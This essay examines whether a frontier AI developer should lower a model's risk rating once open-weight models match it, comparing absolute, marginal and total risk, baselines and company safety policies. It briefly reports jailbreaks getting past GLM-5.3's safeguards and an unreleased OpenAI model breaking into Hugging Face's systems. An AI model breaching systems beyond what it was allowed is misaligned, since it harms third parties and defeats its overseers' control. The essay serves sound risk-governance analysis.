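# Absolute and marginal risk when rating a frontier AI model that open-weight models have matched

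## What a risk rating counts

Companies that build the most capable AI models rate how dangerous each model is and use the rating to decide how to protect it. The ratings cover a few severe harms, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A problem arises when a freely downloadable model matches one that a company has already rated.

Suppose a developer has given its model a high risk rating for help with cyberattacks. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtered the traffic and secured the model's files. Some months later, another company publishes a model of similar ability that anyone can download, with protections that users can remove. The first model hasn't changed, but an attacker it blocks can now use the second, so the first makes less difference to what that attacker can do. The world has also become more dangerous since the developer set the rating. People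 have argued from these facts that the rating should fall, stay the same or rise.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own, and limited the release so that trusted defenders got it first. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a downloadable model, GLM-5.3, with strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its alarm should be treated with some caution. But Lambert (2026), a critic of that alarm, accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos had set, and disputes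 only how much harm followed.

Open-weight models usually match an older closed model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. So the question of absolute or marginal risk tends to come up about a model that is already rated and in use, while the same company's newest model is still ahead of the open-weight ones.

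### Ratings, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) stress that the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them and, by default, does not see how people use them.

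Developers mostly rate models by capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which company policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes policies that focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks and set the points at which a company may pause until its protections are good enough. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, this requirement also applies during development.

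These ratings have practical effects even when the evidence is unsettled. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* covers the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. This rating activated the safeguards for that level, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a later model, Astra, might meet the Critical level.

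Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as refusals, misuse filters, checks on who holds an account, and protection of the weights against theft. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk and the risk that remains after them residual risk. They keep a running record of a company's risks, called a risk register, that lists each risk's rating, causes, safeguards, owner and review date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the register should document the assumptions behind each entry and how the entry has changed over time.

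A capability threshold is a loose stand-in for risk. Older industries set limits on the risk itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation rules accept a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and the UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Frontier AI has few such numbers, so developers measure what a model can do and infer the danger from that. The inference can fail when conditions outside the model change. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, follows the US standards agency NIST in defining risk by the likelihood and size of harm. It concludes that a model considered in isolation has no fixed amount of risk, since the amount can vary with the conditions of deployment. A rival's release leaves the abilities of the developer's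 model unchanged, and the dispute is largely over whether that release is one of the conditions that determine the model's risk.

### Three numbers for one model

The following invented example uses one number, in arbitrary units, for the yearly risk of a single harm, such as serious cyberattacks by small criminal groups. Parity is the point at which an open-weight model matches the developer's model on the ability that matters for this harm. The developer's model has no safeguards, so the figures for it are inherent risk.

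| Invented figures, risk per year | Before parity | After parity |
|---|---|---|
| World with no AI | 1 | 1 |
| World with only the developer's model | 4 | 4 |
| World with only open-weight models | 1.5 | 4 |
| World with both (total risk) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Absolute risk of the developer's model | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Marginal risk of the developer's model | 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7 | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 |

Total risk is the chance of the harm counting every available model, and it rises from 4.2 to 4.5. Absolute risk is the risk the developer's model poses, with no discount for other models, and it stays at 3. Marginal risk is the difference the model makes to total risk, given the other models available. It falls from 2.7 to 0.5, although the developer's model has not changed.

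Two models together add less risk than the sum of what each would add alone. In the example, either model alone would raise risk from 1 to 4 after parity, but both together raise it to 4.5. The second model adds only 0.5 because most, but not all, of the people who would misuse it could already misuse the first. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the real figure would have to be determined empirically.

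Two people can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about the rating. If the rating should measure how much the developer's own decisions change the world's risk, the figure is 0.5 and the rating falls. If it should measure the hazard of the model in its own right, the figure is 3 and the rating stays the same. If it should measure the total risk in the world the model operates in, the figure is 4.5 and the rating rises, though only slightly on these numbers. The size of that increase depends on safeguards. If the developer had protected its model perfectly, total risk would have risen much more, from 1.5 before parity to 4 after it, and the whole increase would have come from outside the company.

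"Absolute" has several meanings in the literature, which can mislead readers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, use "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk, which is 4.5 in the table, not 3. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses "absolute" to mean the opposite of a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a company should state an increase as a number of deaths rather than a percentage. That advice applies to marginal risk too. A model that adds 0.5 to a risk of 4 increases it by only an eighth, but how serious that is depends on how many people a unit represents.

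### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk is a difference, so it means nothing until somebody says what the comparison is with. Williams and colleagues describe four kinds of baseline in use for frontier AI:

- human performance, where evaluators compare the model with people on specific tasks;
- the world at a past date, for instance with only the models available in 2023;
- the developer's own previous model;
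- a competitor's model.

Only the last of these baselines changes when another company releases a model. A baseline fixed at 2023 doesn't include GLM-5.3. A comparison with human experts is also unaffected, and it measures a difference in skill, which somebody still has to translate into a difference in harm. The developer's previous model changes only with the developer's own releases, so a company that improves its models in small steps could find a small marginal risk at every step, even without competitors. Parity therefore lowers a marginal figure only if the developer includes other companies' current models in the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two main options: a pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The marginal figures in the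 table use a post-AI baseline.

Even the absolute figure of 3 is what remains after subtracting the risk in a world with no AI, which has to be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The modellers break a harm into a scenario with separate parameters and use historical frequencies, past cases and incident reports to estimate each parameter as it would be without language models. At least one specialist reviews each scenario. The marginal risk is what language models add to the estimate made without them. This comparison makes sense for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which existed before language models. The method is difficult to apply to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, because a world without AI has no comparable risk to use as a baseline.

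Biological and cyber evaluations have often used a lower baseline, which is what a person could find by searching the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is useful to compare a new language model with other available ones instead, but warns that this practice could let overall risk from AI grow exponentially. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was still unsettled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only those of its competitors. The choice of baseline can matter more than any test result, and in the invented example it accounts for the entire difference between 3 and 0.5.

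### How the idea entered AI policy

Risk comparisons of this kind are older than AI. Under a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI, the idea took hold in the debate over open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that urged practitioners to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technology. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues followed in February 2024, when the US Department of Commerce had been ordered to report to the President on the benefits and risks of open models.

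"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" criticises research that shows an open model can do something dangerous without asking whether people could do it without the model. For example, a language model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but much of that information is on the public internet. The paper proposes six steps for assessing any claim about misuse. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences against that risk, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven published studies and found six incomplete. It said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

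Kapoor and colleagues reached different verdicts for different risks using this framework. They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since users could tune a model to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no skill. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for that, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. This second verdict explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, and the arrival of GLM-5.3 puts that assumption in doubt. The method does not depend on the verdict, and people still use it to judge open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that an open model adds minimal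 risk if it merely replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but concedes that most evaluations still fail to make this comparison systematically.

Some readers took "marginal risk" to mean a small risk, and the authors had to correct them. "Marginal" refers to the comparison, not the size of the risk. A marginal risk can be enormous, as it would be for the first model to give amateurs access to a new weapon. The authors also did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of.

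In 2024 the question was how much risk an open model adds when closed models already exist. Developers of closed models now ask the reverse, how much risk their own models add when open ones already exist. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues could count at least six companies whose safety policies referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. In the invented example, after parity, the developer's model and the open-weight models each add 0.5 if the other is already available. Each side can truthfully report 0.5, but together they have raised the risk by 3.5, so 2.5 of the increase appears in neither report.

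## The case for lowering the rating

The case for lowering the rating is that a developer should choose its safeguards by its model's marginal risk, which is 0.5 after parity in the invented example, and not by the absolute figure of 3. The argument has five steps:

1. A risk rating exists to guide action, above all the choice of safeguards.
2. The way to judge an action is by the difference it makes.
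3. Once an equally able model is free to download, restricting one's own prevents little harm.
4. Safeguards cost money, make the model less useful and weaken the developer against its competitors.
5. The developer should therefore lower the rating, or the safeguards tied to it.

The idea that safeguards should depend on how much risk a model adds already had some basis in company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a capability threshold partly as the point where keeping the existing safeguards would bring "a meaningful increase in the level of risk". If that increase is the reason for stronger safeguards, the reason weakens as the increase shrinks. The policy also called for safeguards proportional to risk, so that the company could concentrate its strictest measures on its most dangerous models. A developer's limited number of security engineers may do more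 good protecting its newest model, which no open-weight model has matched, than an older one that has been matched.

Biosecurity research offers some precedent for lowering the rating. Williams and colleagues point out that one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, while work on a new pathogen creates a new danger. They also note that biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated, and they find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks, because each airline endangers its own passengers, so the deaths add up, whereas an attacker who already has one suitable AI model may gain nothing from a second. The argument for lowering the rating therefore applies to deliberate misuse and has little bearing on harm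 caused by a model malfunctioning.

### What the safeguards buy

In the invented figures, parity reduces the value of the developer's safeguards. If they work perfectly, they remove all of its model's marginal risk, which is 2.7 before parity and 0.5 after it. If their drawbacks are as bad for society as one unit of risk, the safeguards are worth having only before parity.

This reasoning applies to each safeguard separately. A filter that removes 0.2 units of risk at a cost of 0.05 is still worth keeping after parity, but one that removes another 0.3 at a cost of 0.95 is not. So the argument supports dropping the safeguards that reduce risk least for their cost, but rarely all of them.

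Safeguards can use a lot of computing power and delay training. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. These measures protected the training and testing of OpenAI's most advanced models, so they don't show how much a company would save by relaxing safeguards on an older model.

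Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. A filter that refuses to write attack code will refuse some security staff who want to test their own systems. Attackers can download an open-weight model instead, so the filter may mostly hinder people who follow the rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. But if the open-weight model works well enough for attackers to switch to it, defenders can switch too. Society then loses less from the filter than the argument assumes, though the developer still loses the customers who switch.

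The developer pays for its safeguards and loses sales because of them, while the public bears most of the risk. A company that weighs its own costs against other people's risk will relax its safeguards sooner than society would want. Williams and colleagues found that no company's policy openly lists competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards, though they think companies may have it in mind. They add that safety can bring commercial advantages, such as customers' trust and an early start on meeting future regulations.

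### The argument from influence

A developer that cares only about safety might still have a reason to relax its safeguards. If strict safeguards on a matched model drive customers to less careful rivals, the developer has less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Anthropic intended its policy as a proof of concept that other companies could adopt and regulators could learn from, and few will copy a company that is failing. If the safeguards prevent 0.5 units of risk now but the lost influence would add more than 0.5 units later, keeping them makes the world more dangerous.

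This is the most persuasive version of the argument, because it does not depend on putting profit before safety. It is also the hardest to check, because someone has to forecast how many customers the safeguards will drive away, what the developer would have done with its influence, and whether anyone would have listened. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies that move ahead of regulation gain more say in its design, so being strict can also bring influence. Competitive pressure also exists before parity, so the same reasoning could justify relaxing safeguards on a model that nobody has matched. Parity only makes relaxing them less dangerous, because the safeguards then prevent less harm.

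### Policies that lower the rating itself

The company policies that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 differ on whether parity can lower the rating or only the safeguards that go with it.

| Developer | Date of the wording | What the developer compares its model with | What can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without this particular model | The rating |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | The rating |
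| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | The rating, if "tools" includes AI models |
| Anthropic | October 2024, kept in May 2025 | Another developer's model without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer's model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards |

Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to the protection of its model weights.

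Meta's test goes furthest. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if either of two models would be enough for an attack, neither is critical, because the attack does not depend on either one in particular. A model could therefore lose its critical rating when a rival published an equally dangerous one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

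Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that they caused together. The example is an objection to the second step of the argument, because the difference that one company makes is a poor measure of what several companies have done together, even if it may be the right guide to what that company should do next.

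Microsoft's policy is the only one of the three to mention open-weight models by name. When the company decides whether its model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers the model's "marginal capability uplift" over what is *currently* available, which is a post-AI baseline. It also considers other factors, including test results and conditions in society, so parity could lower the rating but would not have to.

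Amazon's wording is more ambiguous. Its thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". That example suggests a comparison with a search engine, so a rival's AI model would not affect the rating. But a downloadable model is also an existing tool. If Amazon counted GLM-5.3 as one, a model of equal ability would offer no material uplift and fall below the threshold.

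All three companies may have revised these policies since October 2025. All three wordings make the comparison part of the rating, so a company can conclude that its model is below the threshold and apply ordinary safeguards without announcing that it has relaxed anything.

### Policies that keep the rating and lower the safeguards

According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version broadened this exception, and the May 2025 version kept the new wording. Under that wording, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's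 stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This fits the argument well, because if one company's restraint no longer does much to reduce the danger, the company should work on something that might, such as rules that bind everyone. But Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the other developer.

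The clause did not change the ratings. To assess whether a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons, Anthropic compared it with the online resources available in 2023. It explained that it wanted to know how much risk current models were creating. A new open-weight model would not affect that comparison. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk, so the clause had no required safeguards to lower in that area. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with one that treats marginal risk differently.

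OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The second, published in April 2025, has a section called "Marginal risk". It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

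- it has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this;
- it judges that the reduction "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

As with Anthropic, the ratings stay the same. A model is rated High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did, regardless of what other developers have released since.

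The clause is broader than the argument behind it. OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own, and the clause covers both. An equal open-weight model is a reason to relax only the safeguards against malicious users, who could use that model instead. Its release does not prevent OpenAI's own model from misbehaving. Within the clause, only the condition about overall risk distinguishes the two kinds of safeguard.

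OpenAI's framework has a second way to take competitors into account. Before a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells the group to consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models. The framework doesn't attach any of the four conditions to this step. The group could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because the baseline risk is already high, and OpenAI might not regard that as an adjustment it had to announce.

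### Would OpenAI's conditions prevent a race to the bottom?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of 15 April, listed the clause and its four conditions among the improvements. Criticism followed within a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released something similar. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a sign of such a race and wrote that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might move the goalposts, playing down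 particular risks just as their models were starting to pose them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post that calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety", nevertheless describes the marginal-risk section as good. Its author doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but thinks a promise to disclose the change is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are. The argument for disclosure is reasonable, because a company under competitive pressure may relax its safeguards with or without a clause, and outsiders are better off knowing.

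The promise to remain more protective than the other developer is weaker than it seems, because it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards almost to that developer's level. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 20% of attempted misuse and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could cut its own to 21% and still keep the promise, and any other developer with the same rule could do likewise. Williams and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which one company abandons the norm and the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, and of a slower erosion through many small reductions. The promise is weaker still when the rival model is open-weight, because users can strip out its protections, which leaves almost any filter on a closed model more protective.

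The case therefore depends mostly on the condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase, and Williams and colleagues note that a company would first have to establish what counts as meaningful. In the invented example, removing perfect safeguards after parity raises total risk by an eighth. That increase may not be meaningful for minor fraud, but it surely is for attacks that could kill thousands of people. A developer could accept every step of the argument for lowering its safeguards and still fail this condition.

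OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The clause requires no outside review and sets no date or event for restoring the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that the company's leadership may override them.

### The position in late 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 clause appears to still be in force. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's sections on assessing and reducing risk contain no clause about competitors, and its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons again uses the tools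 of 2021 as the baseline. It does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgement. The release of an equally capable open-weight model could be one such condition.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported in late September that the company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November, so it is not yet clear whether the marginal-risk clause will remain.

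No company is known to have publicly invoked one of these clauses, either. Williams and colleagues mention no case up to October 2025, and OpenAI's most visible decisions since then have gone in the other direction. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and required stronger safeguards for it. In the weeks before, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run of one type on hold. The hold counts against Marcus's claim that only competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions, although the company was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

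Open-weight models had not caught up with Astra, so it is not a real test of the clause. A real test would be an older model with a High cyber rating, about as old as the models GLM-5.3 has matched. If OpenAI relaxed the safeguards on such a model under its marginal-risk clause, it would have to say so. Under the February 2025 wordings, Meta or Microsoft could relax safeguards by giving the model a lower rating, and outsiders might never learn that a competitor's release was the reason.

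## The case for a fixed baseline

A developer can also compare its model with a world that has no such models, and keep that baseline whatever other companies release. In the invented example, the figure is then 3 both before and after parity, so a rival's release gives the developer no reason to change the rating. On this view, a rating describes what the model could do, much as a poison's label describes how toxic it is whether or not other shops sell it.

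Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined the company's safety levels by comparison with a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. The rest of the baseline could change, so a model's level could fall if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' language models had spread that information. Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and it reasoned that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not become acceptable because other companies' models posed the same risk.

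### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. With a post-AI baseline, each dangerous release makes the comparison easier for the next model to pass. Alaga and Chen warn that if developers shift towards such baselines, each new model may look safe because it adds little risk, while the models together become unacceptably dangerous.

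They make three recommendations:

- developers should say whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline;
- they should be more open about the factors that affect risk;
- they should prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

None of these forbids a post-AI comparison. But a developer could hardly follow the last one with post-AI figures alone, because a long series of small increases does not show when their sum has become unacceptable. To determine that, the developer must either compare risk with some point in the past or estimate total risk.

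The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the same choice. A company can set a static standard at one date, such as 2023, and never adjust it, or it can assess what its model adds to what is possible now. The Forum considers the static standard consistent and clear. It says the moving standard responds to changes in the world, but warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. The Forum leaves the question open, and its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have different policies on it. Anthropic is the only one of these six for which the Forum mentions a fixed date, although OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also uses a fixed comparison with the tools of 2021.

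Fixed baselines can differ from one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared a model with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Capable chatbots already existed by then, so this is not quite a world without AI. The exact year matters less than keeping it fixed, because a company that moved the date forward every two years would be using a post-AI baseline with a delay.

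### How small steps add up

Suppose that risk stood at 1 in 2023, in the same invented units as before, and that each new model adds 0.5. A rule could limit either how much a single release adds to current risk or how far risk rises above its 2023 level.

| Release | Risk added by this release | Risk added since 2023 | Limit of 0.5 per release | Limit of 3 since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 | Within | Within |
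| 6th | 0.5 | 3.0 | Within | Within |
| 7th | 0.5 | 3.5 | Within | Over |
| 10th | 0.5 | 5.0 | Within | Over |

Over ten releases, risk rises from 1 to 6 even though each release stays within the limit on how much risk it can add. A limit on the total increase since 2023 would block the seventh release.

A developer can also stay under a per-release limit by releasing smaller improvements more often. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, makes this point and adds that the problem grows with the number of companies. If ten companies each raise risk by 1% a month, risk rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

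Percentages make the drift worse, because a 10% limit allows an increase of 0.1 when risk is 1 and 0.4 when risk is 4. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank IAPS, recommended that companies define their thresholds as an absolute amount of risk above a given baseline, not as a percentage of it. It also recommended that they consider how much risk other industries tolerate for accidents that kill several people.

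The table doesn't specify whether the limit of 3 applies to each model or to all of them together. If each model can do everything the earlier ones could and a little more, the seventh alone would add 3.5 to the risk in 2023, so its own rating would exceed the limit. But if the seven models bring separate risks, such as different kinds of accidents, each has an absolute risk of only 0.5, and none would exceed the limit even when rated against a fixed baseline. Keeping the total below 3 would then require a limit on combined risk, and someone would have to track that total across companies. Such a limit would also block whichever company came seventh, even though it had added no more risk than the first.

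### Slow drift and sudden races

No developer in the table behaves worse than another. A race to the bottom, by contrast, starts when one careless developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and others quickly weaken theirs to keep up. Williams and colleagues point out that comparing developers with their competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. In the first invented example, one open-weight release cuts the developer's marginal risk from 2.7 to 0.5, and every other company with a similarly capable model could see a similar fall on the same day.

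A race is easier to notice than drift because people can tell when it began and which company started it. Williams and colleagues expect any public backlash to come sooner after a race than after a gradual increase in risk. OpenAI's promise to announce a reduction in safeguards would help outsiders notice a race, but it would help less with drift because each announced change would look harmless. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies have no shared baseline, which may make the drift worse and give people a false sense of safety.

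A fixed baseline directly counters drift as long as the danger comes from growing ability, because the developer can see how far it has moved from the starting point. It does less to counter a race between developers. A developer can no longer cite a rival's release as a reason to lower its rating, but it can still lose customers to that rival and can still decide to abandon the policy.

Some outside assessors already mark companies down for comparing themselves with competitors. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining how much risk it will tolerate.

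### "It would have happened anyway"

Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test has long caused problems when a harm had more than one sufficient cause. In a standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person can say that the house would have burned anyway. If the court accepts this from both, nobody has caused the loss, so many legal systems make an exception and treat both as causes. Two matched AI models can raise the same problem. When an attacker uses one but could as easily have used the other, each developer can point to the other's model and argue that its own made no difference.

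The asbestos example from Williams and colleagues is harder still. Asbestos from any two of the five mines was enough to cause the cancer, so no single mine was either sufficient or necessary. Some courts would still hold all five owners liable. England's highest court reached a similar result for asbestos cancers in 2002, but its reason was that the victims could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. The doctrine varies by country and by the kind of uncertainty. Williams and colleagues present liability for AI companies as a real risk in principle, but do not attempt a full legal analysis.

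They think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them in response to a competitor. The company would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had foreseen it in its own documents. Liability could also arise where several models contribute to harming one person, as could happen with sexual images made without consent.

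The analogy has limits. In the asbestos case the owners' negligence exposed the worker, whereas an attacker chooses to misuse an AI model, and courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of responsibility. A court also assigns blame after the harm, while a developer has to choose safeguards before it. Both developers can be at fault even if neither alone could have prevented the attack. So the legal argument supports calling a matched model dangerous, but it does not settle how much the developer should spend on protecting it.

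### The LessWrong exchange

Krueger argues the moral point with an example from virus research. A laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and it then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. That is right, but it is a weak argument against using marginal risk. Together the two laboratories create a risk of almost 2% a month, so each still adds nearly 1%, and both would also be unacceptable under a marginal assessment. The marginal figure shrinks only when the two risks overlap, as they do when an attacker needs just one of two models.

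Krueger also argued that the marginal discount could not be very large. With three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is probably still unacceptable. A commenter replied with a calculation that assumed each of three developers had an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then to prevent that. It also assumed that the first such system would decide the outcome permanently, because a safe one would prevent later unsafe ones.

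The chance that at least one of the three developers builds the system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If the system is built, the chance of catastrophe is 90%, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers, the total is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. The first developer alone would create a risk of 72%, which is most of the total.

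Krueger conceded that the original analysis was too naive and agreed to edit the post, but noted that the analysis is more accurate when the risks are smaller. For example, if each developer has a 3% chance of building the system instead of 80%, total risk is about 7.9% and the third developer adds about 2.5 percentage points, close to a third of the total.

The correction strengthens Krueger's conclusion in one respect. Catastrophe is more than ten times as likely in one version as in the other, but the third developer's marginal risk is between 2.5 and 3 percentage points in both. A company that reported only its marginal risk would therefore give nearly the same figure in both versions. If it measured risk against a world with no such developers, it would report 72% in one and 2.7% in the other.

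But the calculation also shows how little a single developer could achieve by dropping out, as defenders of marginal risk have argued. Krueger's answer is that developers should coordinate so that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks, and the commenter agreed that marginal risk leaves this possibility out. Krueger added that when one project alone is so dangerous, its developer probably has little reason to start it. The problem is then mainly trust, since each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would too. Another commenter objected that people build advanced AI because they believe they improve the odds of a good future, not because their marginal risk is small. Krueger replied that the criticism was aimed at the official use of the concept, not at anyone's personal reasons.

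### What rail regulators compare with

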